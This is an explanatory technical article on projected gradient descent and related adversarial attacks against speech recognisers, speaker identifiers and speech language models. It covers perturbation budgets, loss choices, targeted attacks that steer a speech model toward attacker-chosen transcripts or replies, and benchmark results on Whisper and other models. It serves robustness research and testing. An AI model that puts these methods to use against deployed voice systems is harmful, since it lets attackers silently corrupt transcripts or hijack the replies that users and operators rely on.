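# Projected gradient descent attacks on speech models, and whether robustness to PGD implies robustness to other gradient-based attacks

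## Speech models and small changes to their input

A projected gradient descent (PGD) attack is a procedure for finding a small change to a neural network's input that makes the network's output wrong. The attacker computes how the network's error responds to each number in the input, shifts those numbers in the direction that increases the error, brings the total change back within a fixed limit, and repeats. Researchers developed such attacks on image classifiers and then applied them to speech, where the input is a recording and the change is faint noise. PGD is now the usual test of whether a speech model withstands deliberate noise, and people often assume that a model that passes is safe from all gradient-based attacks. Whether this is true depends on what the model computes, what the attacker may change and how the tester scores the results.

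### The models

Speech recognition converts speech into text. Abdullah, Warren and colleagues describe the usual pipeline in *SoK* (2020), an overview of attacks on voice systems. Software filters the recording, cuts it into short overlapping frames and extracts features from each one. A neural network turns the features into probabilities over characters, and a decoder turns the probabilities into words. The decoder is needed because a network that labels every 20-millisecond slice of a word produces repeated letters and gaps, and many different strings can stand for the same word. Whisper, a family of recognisers from OpenAI, is a frequent target of attacks. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained it on 680,000 hours of transcribed audio from the internet (*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, 2022). Whisper's encoder converts up to 30 seconds of audio into a sequence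 of vectors, and its decoder writes the transcript one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

*Adversarial Attack and Defense Strategies for Deep Speaker Recognition Systems* (Jati, Hsu and colleagues, 2020) divides speaker recognition, the task of determining who is talking, into identification and verification. In identification, the model picks one speaker from a closed list it saw in training. In verification, it checks whether a recording matches the voice of the person the speaker claims to be. The paper's experiments use identification, with 251 speakers. An identification network outputs one probability per speaker, with no decoder after it, so identification is the speech task closest to image classification, where most of the theory of attacks comes from.

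A speech language model is a language model that takes spoken input through an audio encoder. *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models* (Arora, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes the common design, in which a speech encoder produces vectors, an adapter reshapes them to resemble the language model's own word vectors, and the language model processes them together with a text prompt and writes a reply. SALMONN, Qwen2-Audio and Phi-4-Multimodal, the models that *Transcribe, Translate, or Transliterate* (2025) examines, all use this design. Developers often leave the pretrained encoder and language model frozen, so any weakness in a popular encoder can carry over to the models built on it.

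Some designs convert the audio into discrete symbols partway through. A cascade runs a recogniser first and passes the resulting text to an ordinary language model. Other models round the encoder's vectors to the nearest entry in a fixed codebook. A tiny change in the audio usually leaves the text or codebook entries unchanged, so a gradient-based attack gets no useful gradient through that step.

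### From waveform to output

All of these models take a recording as a list of numbers. The recorder measures the sound wave at the microphone thousands of times a second and stores each measurement as one sample. *Audio Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2018) uses 16,000 samples per second, each a signed 16-bit integer with a largest magnitude of $2^{15}$, or 32,768. Dividing by that number puts every sample between −1 and 1, with silence at 0. Most speech models still require 16,000 samples per second, according to *Robust Assamese Speech Recognition through Controlled Fine-Tuning of Whisper Models* (2026).

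Many models, including Whisper, first convert the waveform into a mel spectrogram, a grid that records the sound's energy in each frequency band at each moment. *Mel Frequency Spectral Domain Defenses against Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems* (Mehlman, Sreeram and colleagues, 2022) describes the steps. The software cuts the waveform into overlapping frames and takes the Fourier transform of each frame, which gives its strength at every frequency. It then adds up those strengths through a bank of triangular filters, which are narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones because human hearing distinguishes high frequencies less finely. Most systems then take the logarithm of the results. Whisper uses 25-millisecond frames, one every 10 milliseconds, and 80 filters, so five seconds of speech (80,000 samples) become about 500 columns of 80 numbers.

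Each of these operations has a derivative, apart from isolated points that cause little trouble in practice. Write $m(x)$ for the spectrogram of a waveform $x$, $f$ for the network, and $L$ for the loss, the number that measures how far the network's output is from the correct answer $y$. The chain rule then gives

$$\nabla_x L = J_m(x)^{\top}\, \nabla_m L\big(f(m), y\big),$$

where $J_m(x)$ is the matrix of derivatives of the spectrogram with respect to the samples. The procedure that trains the network already supplies the loss's sensitivity to every cell of the spectrogram. One further step backwards turns this into a sensitivity to every sample of the audio.

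Carlini and Wagner optimised through the preprocessing of DeepSpeech, a neural speech recogniser, at a time when this was considered difficult. Jati and colleagues built a differentiable front end into their speaker model for the same purpose, and they point out that much of the earlier work on speaker recognition had perturbed the features rather than the audio. The difference matters in practice because an attacker who edits a spectrogram still has to find a sound that produces it, and there may be no such sound because neighbouring frames overlap.

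### What the attacker knows and wants

An adversarial perturbation is a change $\delta$ to an input $x$, small by some stated measure, that makes the model's output on $x+\delta$ wrong although a person would give the same answer as before. The attacker chooses $\delta$ to cause this error, which distinguishes it from ordinary noise. In *There is more than one kind of robustness*, Olivier and Raj (2022) describe this as the difference between average and worst-case perturbations, and they found that Whisper's robustness to average perturbations does not extend to worst-case ones.

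In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's architecture and parameters and can compute its gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most submit recordings and see the outputs. Speech language models have made an intermediate case common, since the encoder may be public while the rest of the model is private. *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder* (2025) calls this setting gray-box and shows that gradients through the encoder alone are enough to steer the whole model.

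An attacker without access to a model can prepare a perturbation on their own model and hope that it transfers. Abdullah and colleagues found that perturbations from gradient-based optimisation almost never transfer between speech recognisers, even when the two share architecture, training data and random seed. Olivier and Raj (2022), in *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks*, later found that perturbations do transfer between models fine-tuned from the same pretrained encoder, Wav2Vec2. PGD is normally a white-box attack. Jati and colleagues defend white-box testing because it does not rely on any part of the model staying secret.

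An untargeted attack succeeds if the output is wrong in any way, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the output is the one the attacker chose beforehand. Targeted attacks on a speech recogniser are much harder, since the attacker needs one particular sentence out of a huge number of possible ones. Researchers disagree about which kind deserves attention. Carlini and Wagner considered untargeted attacks usually uninteresting because a misspelt word in a transcript does little for an attacker. That argument is weaker now, because the untargeted perturbations that Olivier and Raj made for Whisper leave transcripts too garbled for uses such as video captioning.

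### Keeping score

For transcripts, the standard measure is the word error rate. Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, give the formula:

$$\mathrm{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N} \times 100\%,$$

where $S$, $D$ and $I$ count the substituted, deleted and inserted words and $N$ is the number of words in the reference transcript. Insertions have no ceiling, so the rate can pass 100%. If someone says four words and the model writes nine, all wrong, there are four substitutions and five insertions, and the word error rate is 225%. Attacks do reach such territory: Mehlman and colleagues measured 115.4% on an undefended recogniser. With a targeted attack, it matters which reference the tester uses. A low error rate against the attacker's chosen sentence means that the attack worked.

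Word error rates from different papers are only roughly comparable. Radford and colleagues saw the rate fall by up to 50 percent on some datasets when they standardised details such as contractions, with no change in what the model recognised. The word error rate is also based on counting errors, so it has no useful gradient. Attackers instead increase the loss and rely on this to increase the errors too.

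For a classifier such as a speaker identifier, the corresponding measure is robust accuracy. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark for image classifiers, defines it as the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation. Computing this share exactly is generally intractable, and for norm-bounded perturbations it is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. Testers therefore run an attack and count the inputs that the model still classifies correctly.

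Suppose a model identifies the speaker correctly in 90 of 100 recordings, and an attack causes errors on 50 of those. The tester reports a robust accuracy of 40%. For each of the remaining 40 recordings, either no allowed perturbation changes the answer, or one does and the attack missed it. A different attack might succeed on 10 of the 40, which would lower the figure to 30%. Further attacks cannot raise it, because one successful perturbation proves that a recording is vulnerable. Robust accuracy under one attack is therefore an upper bound on the true value. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) explain in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* that stronger attacks cause more misclassifications and so tighten the bound. A lower bound requires a mathematical proof about the model, and Croce and colleagues note that such proofs often understate robustness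 by a wide margin. Word error rate rises when attacks succeed, so the rate under one attack is a lower bound on the worst that an attacker could cause.

### How large is a small change?

The size of $\delta$ is usually measured by one of two norms. The l-infinity norm, $\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$, is the largest change to any single sample. The l2 norm, $\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$, is the square root of the total energy of the change. An attacker's perturbation budget, $\varepsilon$, caps one of these norms, and all the inputs within the cap form a norm ball around the original recording.

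Audio researchers often state the size relative to the speech, as a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) in decibels:

$$\mathrm{SNR} = 20 \log_{10} \frac{\|x\|_2}{\|\delta\|_2}.$$

A higher figure means a quieter attack. *Human Speech Perception in Noise* (2024) uses the equivalent form, ten times the logarithm of the ratio of powers, which makes 0 dB the point where speech and noise are equally strong. (In *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks*, the factor 20 has slipped inside the logarithm, but the budgets that Olivier and Raj derive there follow the correct formula.)

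Take five seconds of speech at 16,000 samples per second, so $D = 80{,}000$ samples, with a root-mean-square level of 0.05. The l2 norm of the speech is $0.05 \times \sqrt{80{,}000} \approx 14.1$. Let the attacker change each sample by at most 0.002. The perturbation has the most energy when every sample moves by the full amount, and its l2 norm is then $0.002 \times \sqrt{80{,}000} \approx 0.57$. The ratio of the two norms is 25, and the SNR is about 28 dB. Any perturbation that leaves part of the budget unused is quieter, so 28 dB is a floor. The same arithmetic gives these figures for other budgets:

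| Largest change per sample | In 16-bit units | Lowest possible SNR | Largest possible l2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 16 | 40 dB | 0.14 |
| 0.0015 | 49 | 30 dB | 0.42 |
| 0.002 | 66 | 28 dB | 0.57 |
| 0.005 | 164 | 20 dB | 1.41 |
| 0.01 | 328 | 14 dB | 2.83 |

Attacks with the same l-infinity budget can add very different amounts of noise, so measured SNRs are not always close to the minimum. Jati and colleagues used a budget of 0.002 and got a mean SNR of about 30 dB, which is near the minimum. For Whisper, Olivier and Raj report averages of 38 dB at 0.005 and 49 dB at 0.0015, both about 18 dB above the minimums in the table. For speech as loud as in the example, a typical sample therefore moved by about an eighth of what the budget permitted.

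The conversion does not work in reverse, because an l2 ball of radius 0.57 contains more than the perturbations that stay within 0.002 per sample. It also contains a single click of height 0.57, 283 times the per-sample limit. The SNR floor for a per-sample budget does not depend on the recording's length, because $\sqrt{D}$ cancels. A fixed l2 budget, however, allows less noise per second as the recording grows. With speech at the example's level, an l2 norm of 1.5 corresponds to an SNR of 19.5 dB over five seconds and about 24 dB over fifteen.

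Olivier and Raj's rule of thumb in *Recent improvements* is that the noise does not disturb comprehension at an SNR of about 20 dB and becomes imperceptible at roughly 30 to 40 dB. Carlini and Wagner compare their perturbations, at −31 dB, to the background noise of a quiet room while a person talks. Their figure compares the loudest sample of the noise with the loudest sample of the speech, so it is not an SNR. If the speech in the example peaks at 0.5, a budget of 0.002 is −48 dB on their scale.

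In listening tests, people notice these changes more often than the rule of thumb suggests. Qin and colleagues played single clips to online listeners and asked whether they heard any background noise, such as static. Listeners said yes for 66% of the examples made with Carlini and Wagner's method and for 19% of the clean recordings. On the 16-bit scale, *WaveGuard* (2021) puts the largest change in Carlini and Wagner's examples at 100 units and describes 500 as fairly perceptible. The example's 66 units would therefore probably sound like a faint hiss that an attentive listener often notices, most easily in the pauses, where no speech covers it. The words stay intelligible. In *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (2023), the 25 participants could still transcribe the speech correctly after every attack.

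Neither norm accounts for pitch, although human hearing depends heavily on it. In *From Inaudible Inputs to Model Failures*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) added very low-frequency tones to recordings and asked people to rate how audible the interference was, from 1 to 7. The average rating was 1.33, compared with 1.17 for clean audio, yet the tones cut the accuracy of speech language models by up to 67 percentage points. People would have heard a hiss with the same energy, even though its l2 norm and SNR would have been the same.

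## How projected gradient descent perturbs a recording

### A single step

Write $g$ for the gradient $\nabla_x L$, which has one entry per audio sample. For a small enough change $\delta$, the loss is close to linear:

$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \sum_i g_i \delta_i.$$

Suppose the attacker may move each sample by at most $\alpha$. Each term of the sum involves only one sample, so the attacker can maximise the terms separately, moving sample $i$ up by $\alpha$ where $g_i$ is positive and down by $\alpha$ where it is negative. The best step is $\delta = \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g)$, which raises the loss by about $\alpha \|g\|_1$, where $\|g\|_1 = \sum_i |g_i|$ is the l1 norm of the gradient. Samples with tiny gradients move as far as samples with large ones, because moving one sample does not reduce how far the others can move.

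This calculation explains how inaudibly small changes can raise the loss substantially. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) point out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that their combined effect grows in proportion to the number of inputs, while the largest single change stays the same. In the five-second recording with 80,000 samples and a limit of 0.002, suppose that moving one sample by 0.002 raises the loss by only 0.00002 on average. All 80,000 moves together then raise it by 1.6. If the loss is the negative logarithm of the correct answer's probability, that probability falls to about a fifth of its former value. Random noise of the same size has almost no effect because its contributions mostly cancel. For gradients of similar magnitude, its typical effect is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{80{,}000}$, or about 283.

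Goodfellow and colleagues turned the calculation into an attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which spends the whole budget in one step:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y)\big).$$

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one forward pass and one backward pass through the network. For logistic regression, where the score is a linear function of the input, FGSM finds the exact worst perturbation in the l-infinity ball. In one test, a logistic regression model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate had a 99% error rate under the attack.

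FGSM uses the gradient at the original recording to predict the loss all the way to the edge of the ball, but deep networks are not linear, so this prediction can be wrong. In their lecture notes *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018) discourage using FGSM for this reason. Changing thousands of samples at once also changes the gradient, so a direction that raises the loss at the start may lower it halfway to the edge.

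### Repeating the step

PGD takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard test for image classifiers. With $x^{(k)}$ for the recording after $k$ steps, the update is

$$x^{(k+1)} = \Pi\Big(x^{(k)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^{(k)}, y)\big)\Big).$$

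The operator $\Pi$ is the projection. It replaces a point outside the allowed set with the nearest point inside it. For an l-infinity ball this means clipping: any sample that has moved more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value goes back to exactly $\varepsilon$, and the other samples stay where they are. An implementation also clips the result to the valid range for audio, −1 to 1. (Mądry and colleagues print the gradient as taken at $x$ rather than at $x^{(k)}$. Read literally, that would make every step point the same way, and with enough steps the attack would end where FGSM does.)

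Under an l2 budget, both the step and the projection change. The best step of length $\alpha$ is $\alpha\, g / \|g\|_2$, the gradient rescaled to that length, and the gain is about $\alpha \|g\|_2$. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, lists the one-step version as the "Fast Gradient L2" method. The step changes the samples with the largest gradients most, because all samples share one budget. The projection multiplies the whole perturbation by $\varepsilon/\|\delta\|_2$ whenever its norm exceeds $\varepsilon$. If three samples have changed by 3, 0 and 4 units, the norm is 5, and a budget of 4 shrinks the changes to 2.4, 0 and 3.2, whereas clipping each sample at 4 would leave them as they were.

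### An example with three samples

Consider a recording of three samples, with a budget of 0.002 per sample and a step size of 0.001. Let $u_1$, $u_2$ and $u_3$ be the changes to the samples in thousandths, so the budget is 2 and the step is 1. Let the loss be

$$L = 1 + 0.4u_1 + 0.2u_2 + 0.2u_3 - 0.2u_1u_3.$$

The last term makes the effect of changing sample 3 depend on the change to sample 1, a simple stand-in for the interactions in a network. The gradient is $(0.4 - 0.2u_3,\ 0.2,\ 0.2 - 0.2u_1)$. The attack starts at a random point in the ball, here (0.5, −1.5, 0), where the loss is 0.9.

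| Step | Gradient before the step | Changes after the step | Changes after clipping | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.4, 0.2, 0.1) | (1.5, −0.5, 1.0) | (1.5, −0.5, 1.0) | 1.4 |
| 2 | (0.2, 0.2, −0.1) | (2.5, 0.5, 0.0) | (2.0, 0.5, 0.0) | 1.9 |
| 3 | (0.4, 0.2, −0.2) | (3.0, 1.5, −1.0) | (2.0, 1.5, −1.0) | 2.3 |
| 4 | (0.6, 0.2, −0.2) | (3.0, 2.5, −2.0) | (2.0, 2.0, −2.0) | 2.6 |

The linear approximation predicts that the first step will add 0.7 to the loss, which is the step size times the l1 norm of the gradient. The step adds only 0.5, because samples 1 and 3 both rise and the last term reduces the loss when they do. By the second step, sample 1 has risen far enough to make the gradient for sample 3 negative, so the step lowers sample 3. The same step pushes sample 1 over the budget, and the projection brings it back to 2. After step 4, the perturbation is at a corner of the box,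 and clipping would return any further step to the same point. For this loss function, that corner gives the highest loss anywhere in the box.

FGSM does worse here. At the original recording the loss is 1 and all three gradients are positive, so FGSM moves every sample up by 2, which raises the loss to 1.8. It moves sample 3 the wrong way because the gradient at the starting point doesn't show the reversal.

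In *Adversarial Attacks on Spoofing Countermeasures of Automatic Speaker Verification*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2019) compared PGD with FGSM on detectors that separate genuine speech from synthetic speech. They perturbed the spectrogram and then converted it back to sound. They set the PGD step size so that the steps in a run added up to the budget, which meant PGD could move no farther than FGSM. At their largest budget, FGSM raised the equal error rate of the biggest detector from 4% to 48%, and PGD raised it to 93%. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where false acceptances and false rejections are equally common. Liu and colleagues also restarted PGD five times, so recomputing the gradient may not account for the whole difference.

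### Where the attack starts

*Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) described the repeated, clipped sign step a year before Mądry and colleagues did, calling it the "basic iterative method". That method starts at the original input, whereas Mądry and colleagues started PGD at a random point in the ball. The attacker can run PGD again from other points.

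In the three-sample example the starting point hardly matters, since the basic iterative method reaches the same corner in five steps. It can matter a great deal for a model trained against attacks. *From adversarial examples to training robust models*, a tutorial chapter with code, warns that such a model's loss can be nearly flat at the training inputs and steep a short distance away. The first gradient is then useless to an attack that starts at the input, and a random start avoids this problem.

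Gradient steps can also end at a local maximum, where no small change raises the loss even though it is higher elsewhere in the ball. Restarts address this by running the attack several times. Liu and colleagues keep the run with the highest loss. To measure robust accuracy, a tester can count the attack on a recording as successful if any run succeeds. Ten restarts take ten times as much computation, and they help only if the starting points differ.

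Speech researchers use the name PGD loosely. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Speech Recognition Systems* (Żelasko, Joshi et al., 2021) describes a PGD attack that starts at the clean waveform, with no mention of restarts. By the distinction above, this is the basic iterative method. Reported robustness to PGD may therefore have been tested with only a single deterministic run.

### Step size, number of steps and stopping

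The step size times the number of steps, divided by the budget, is a quick check on how thoroughly an attack can search. If this ratio is 1 and the attack starts at the original recording, a sample can reach its limit only if its gradient keeps the same sign in every step. Kurakin and colleagues used a ratio of up to 1.25 for images, which was enough to reach the edge of the ball while limiting computation. Attacks on speech vary much more. *Hear No Evil* (Das and Chau, 2022) used an l2 ball and up to 2,000 steps to make a recogniser output chosen transcripts.

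| Attack | Budget | Step size | Steps | Total step length ÷ budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jati and colleagues, speaker identification | 0.002 per sample | budget ÷ 5 | 100 | 20 |
| Żelasko and colleagues, speech recognition | 0.0001 to 0.2 per sample | budget ÷ 5 | 7 | 1.4 |
| Liu and colleagues, spoofing detection | 0.1 to 5 per spectrogram cell | budget ÷ number of steps | 10 in their example | 1 |
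| Das and Chau, speech recognition | 2.0 in l2 norm | 0.05 | 500 to 2,000 | 12.5 to 50 |

With seven steps, each a fifth of the budget, the perturbation to each sample can change direction about once. Żelasko and colleagues themselves call their PGD weak. But recent attacks on audio encoders still use long runs. For example, *Concept-Based Adversarial Audio* (2026) reports 1,000 steps from a random start with a budget of 0.0025.

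Das and Chau found that the attack became more successful with more steps. They measured the word error rate against the attacker's chosen text, so a lower rate is better for the attacker. Between 500 and 2,000 steps, the rate fell from 93% to 50% for a recogniser with an attention decoder, and from 38% to 7% for one that used the CTC loss, described below. The perturbation can reach the edge of the ball in 40 steps, so nearly all of this improvement came from rearranging the noise within the ball. The error rates were still falling at 2,000 steps, and a test that stopped at 500 would have made the attention decoder look almost immune.

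A large step size changes the perturbation quickly but prevents it from converging. If the step is twice the budget, each update moves every sample with a nonzero gradient to its upper or lower limit, so the attack never tries the values in between. With a very small step, the attack may run out of iterations before it has changed the recording much. Auto-PGD, a later variant, adjusts the step size as it runs.

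Most testers fix the number of steps in advance. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD until the loss stopped rising, to study how high it could go. An attacker who only wants a speaker identifier to be wrong can stop at the first wrong answer. An attacker trying to raise a word error rate has no such stopping point, because more steps may raise it further. In either case, keeping the best perturbation found is safer than keeping the last one, because a fixed step size can overshoot.

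### Leaving out the projection

Without the projection, nothing keeps the perturbation within the budget. In the three-sample example, sample 1 would be at 4.5 after four steps, more than twice its limit. With Jati and colleagues' settings, 100 steps of 0.0004 could move a sample by 0.04, twenty times the budget. If every sample in the five-second example moved that far, the signal-to-noise ratio would drop from 28 dB to about 2 dB, making the noise nearly as strong as the speech.

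Without projection, the number of steps determines how loud the attack can get. Two such attacks with the same step size are not comparable if one ran for longer, and a high success rate may only mean that the attacker drowned out the speech. Readers therefore have to rely on the measured size of the perturbations, as with the unprojected attack on speech language models in *SpeechGuard*. With Liu and colleagues' step size, however, a run that started at the original input could never leave the ball, so projection would have no effect, but a run from a random start still needs it.

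### The loss for each kind of output

PGD works with any loss that has a useful gradient, and the choice of loss determines what the attack achieves. For speaker identification, Jati and colleagues use cross-entropy, $-\log p(y \mid x)$, where $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the network assigns to the true speaker. This loss is about 0.1 when the probability is 90% and 4.6 when it is 1%.

A transcript is harder to score, because nobody has marked which frame belongs to which letter. Connectionist temporal classification (CTC) solves this by adding up every possibility. An alignment assigns each frame a character or a blank. Merging repeated characters and then deleting the blanks turns the alignment into text. With three frames, five alignments produce the text "ab": a-a-b, a-b-b, a-b-blank, a-blank-b and blank-a-b. The probability of an alignment is the product of its per-frame probabilities,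 and the loss for a text $p$ is

$$L_{\mathrm{CTC}}(x, p) = -\log \sum_{\pi \in \Pi(p)} \prod_i f(x)^i_{\pi_i},$$

where $\Pi(p)$ is the set of alignments that produce $p$, and $f(x)^i_{\pi_i}$ is the probability of character $\pi_i$ at frame $i$. The number of alignments grows exponentially with length, but dynamic programming computes the sum efficiently, as Carlini and Wagner explain in their work on DeepSpeech.

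For a recogniser like Whisper, the loss adds up the negative log-probability of each token in the reference transcript, given the audio and the tokens before it. Some recognisers have both a CTC output and a decoder. To attack one of these, Das and Chau use a weighted average of the CTC loss and the decoder loss, with the same weights that the recogniser uses to choose its transcript.

For a speech language model, the same token-by-token sum applies to the written reply:

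$$L(x, a) = -\sum_j \log p(a_j \mid a_{<j},\, x,\, q),$$

where $a$ is the reference answer and $q$ is the text prompt. It is the obvious choice, and it can be a poor one. Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *SoundBreak*, attacked VideoLLaMA2, a model that takes audio, video and text, by changing only the audio. They trained one perturbation to work across many recordings, and they stepped along the gradient itself instead of its sign. On a question-answering benchmark called AVQA, raising the loss of the correct answer flipped 10% of the answers that the model had got right. A different loss, which pushed the audio encoder's output away from its original direction, flipped 89%. A tester who had tried only the answer loss would have concluded that the model was fairly robust.

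Attackers can use other losses to produce other behaviour. The attack in *Never Stop Speaking* (2026) is designed to keep a speech model talking for as long as possible. Reply length is a whole number with no gradient, so the attack instead lowers the score of the token that ends the reply. A second loss term keeps the encoder's features close to the originals to preserve the meaning of the speech. *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder* compares two ways to make a model give a chosen reply. One backpropagates the loss on the target text through the whole model. The other makes the encoder's output resemble its output for a synthetic recording of the target command.

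### Away from the truth or towards a target

An untargeted attack climbs the loss of the true label, as in the updates above. A targeted attack descends the loss of the attacker's chosen output $t$, so the sign of the step is reversed:

$$x^{(k+1)} = \Pi\Big(x^{(k)} - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^{(k)}, t)\big)\Big).$$

Kurakin and colleagues describe both untargeted and targeted forms of the attack. They used the targeted form on images because an untargeted attack on a classifier with 1,000 classes may only make it confuse one breed of sled dog with another. As the target, they chose the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability.

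The signs in published formulas can be wrong, or can depend on how the loss is defined. Żelasko and colleagues describe steps that minimise the loss of a target phrase, but they print a plus sign, which would drive the transcript away from that phrase. Hussain and colleagues correctly subtract the gradient in an untargeted attack because they have already put a minus sign in front of the loss. Checking that the loss moves in the intended direction can catch a sign error when reimplementing an attack.

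An attack optimized toward a target phrase can ruin a transcript without producing that phrase. Żelasko and colleagues found that larger perturbation budgets ruined the transcripts in their FGSM and PGD experiments, but the word error rate against the target phrase stayed close to 100%. They therefore treat these attacks as denial of service, and they suspect that more PGD steps would have brought the transcripts closer to the target.

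### The Carlini-Wagner attack

PGD fixes the size of the change and looks for the most damage. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, approached the problem from the other side and looked for the smallest change that produces a chosen answer $t$. In the l2 version, the attacker minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} Z_i(x+\delta) - Z_t(x+\delta),\ -\kappa\Big).$$

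The $Z_i$ are the logits, the raw scores that the network converts into probabilities. The margin is the highest competing score minus the target's score, so it is positive while the target's score is lower. With $\kappa = 0$, the second term drops to zero once the target's score matches the highest competing score, and the optimiser then only shrinks $\delta$. With a larger $\kappa$, the target's score must exceed the highest competing score by $\kappa$, which requires a larger change to the recording but produces a higher-confidence error.

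The constant $c$ sets how much weight the objective gives to success relative to the size of the change. If $c$ is too small, the objective is lowest when nothing changes. If it is too large, the optimiser reaches the target quickly but makes a larger change than necessary. Carlini and Wagner search for the smallest $c$ that works, and in their comparison of losses they tried 20 values for each image, running 10,000 optimisation steps for each value. They also used the hyperbolic tangent to write each pixel as a function of an unrestricted variable, so they did not need to clip pixels to the valid range.

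They compared seven losses, and the best produced changes about a third the size of those from cross-entropy, the worst. They attribute cross-entropy's poor result to its gradient, which is tiny at the original image and hundreds of thousands of times larger near the adversarial one, so no single $c$ suits the whole search. This is less of a problem for PGD because its sign step discards the gradient's size.

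For speaker identification, Jati and colleagues use an untargeted version, in which the true speaker's score must fall below the strongest rival's. Attacking a transcript takes more work. For DeepSpeech, Carlini and Wagner first minimised $\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot L_{\mathrm{CTC}}(x+\delta, t)$ while capping the loudest sample of the perturbation. Each time they reached the target transcript, they lowered the cap and continued, until they found no further solution. This took about an hour per recording on one graphics card in 2018.

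They then fixed the alignment that this search had found and replaced the CTC loss with a margin for each frame. CTC keeps rewarding the optimiser for making already correct letters more certain, and the margin does not. The average perturbation became 7 dB quieter, at −38 dB on their scale. The gain came at a price: the quieter examples reliably fooled only a greedy decoder, which takes the likeliest character in every frame, and often failed against a decoder that compares several candidate transcripts. (The margin in the paper has its sign reversed. As printed, it would reward the optimiser for making the target letter less likely.)

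PGD gives the model's failure rate at one perturbation budget, while the Carlini-Wagner attack gives a perturbation size for each recording. The Carlini-Wagner success rate means little by itself, since an attacker with no limit on perturbation size can nearly always succeed. Carlini and Wagner's 100% success on DeepSpeech is informative only together with the perturbation size of −31 dB.

A tester can convert the smallest changes that make a model fail into a failure rate by counting how many fall within a given budget. If the smallest changes for four recordings are 0.0004, 0.001, 0.003 and 0.006 per sample, the model fails on two of the four at a budget of 0.002. A perfect PGD search at that budget would find the same two failures. This comparison works only if PGD and the attack that finds the smallest changes use the same norm, and often they do not. For example, Jati and colleagues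 ran PGD with a per-sample limit and the Carlini-Wagner attack with the l2 norm.

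## What PGD does to speech models with no defence

Speech recognisers with no defence fail under PGD at noise levels that leave the words clear to a listener. *TransferBreaker* (Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2026) attacked four public recognisers in Polish, Portuguese and Arabic: Whisper medium, Whisper large-v3-turbo, a multilingual Wav2Vec2, and MMS-1B. The attack ran 50 steps of PGD with momentum, which carries part of the earlier gradients into each new step, and kept the SNR at 27 dB or above. The average word error rate rose from 24.5% to 136%, and all twelve combinations of model and language reached at least 100%. An average of 136% means the models inserted at least 36 extra words for every 100 spoken.

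The attacked Polish recordings scored 0.97 out of 1 on an automatic measure of intelligibility and 3.0 on PESQ, a measure of sound quality that has a maximum of about 4.5. Nafez and colleagues describe the noise as a steady, faint hiss that a listener may notice in the pauses.

Newer models have replaced many of the speech recognisers tested before 2025, so the figures from that period are of historical interest. The older studies are still useful because some of them isolate what makes a model easier or harder to attack.

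### Training data helps mainly against random noise

Whisper's huge and varied training set makes it much better than earlier recognisers at handling ordinary noise. In 2022, Olivier and Raj tested whether this training also protects it from PGD. They compared Whisper with a recogniser of similar design trained only on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings. The random noise was as loud as the speech (a signal-to-noise ratio of 0 dB). The PGD noise, made with 200 steps under an l2 budget, was 40 or 35 dB quieter than the speech.

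| Model (parameters) | Clean | White noise, 0 dB | PGD, 40 dB | PGD, 35 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech-only model (165 million) | 2.4% | 89.1% | 63.2% | 75.9% |
| Whisper small, English-only (244 million) | 1.9% | 46.1% | 53.9% | 67.2% |
| Whisper small, multilingual (244 million) | 2.0% | 52.0% | 61.5% | 75.4% |
| Whisper tiny, multilingual (39 million) | 5.8% | 93.2% | 96.1% | 103% |
| Whisper large, multilingual (1,550 million) | 1.6% | 32.6% | 34.1% | 45.3% |

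Whisper small is the fairest match for the LibriSpeech model, because the two are close in size and clean accuracy. In white noise, Whisper small's word error rate is 37 to 43 points lower than the LibriSpeech model's. Under PGD at 35 dB, that advantage shrinks to 9 points for the English-only version and half a point for the multilingual one. Olivier and Raj attacked only 75 recordings, so differences of a few points may be chance, but the drop in Whisper small's advantage from white noise to PGD is far too large to be chance.

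Whisper large resists PGD best, which suggests that size helps. But PGD noise at 40 dB still does slightly more damage to it than white noise at 0 dB, which has 10,000 times the power.

Multilingual Whisper models have a further weakness, because they detect the language before they transcribe. Olivier and Raj used 30 steps of PGD at 45 dB to make Whisper medium detect the wrong language. The word error rate passed 100% for Armenian and Lithuanian, which are rare in Whisper's training data, even though the attack targeted only language detection. They also fitted a single perturbation, at about 40 dB, to 70 recordings, and it raised the word error rate on new recordings by 20 to 40 points.

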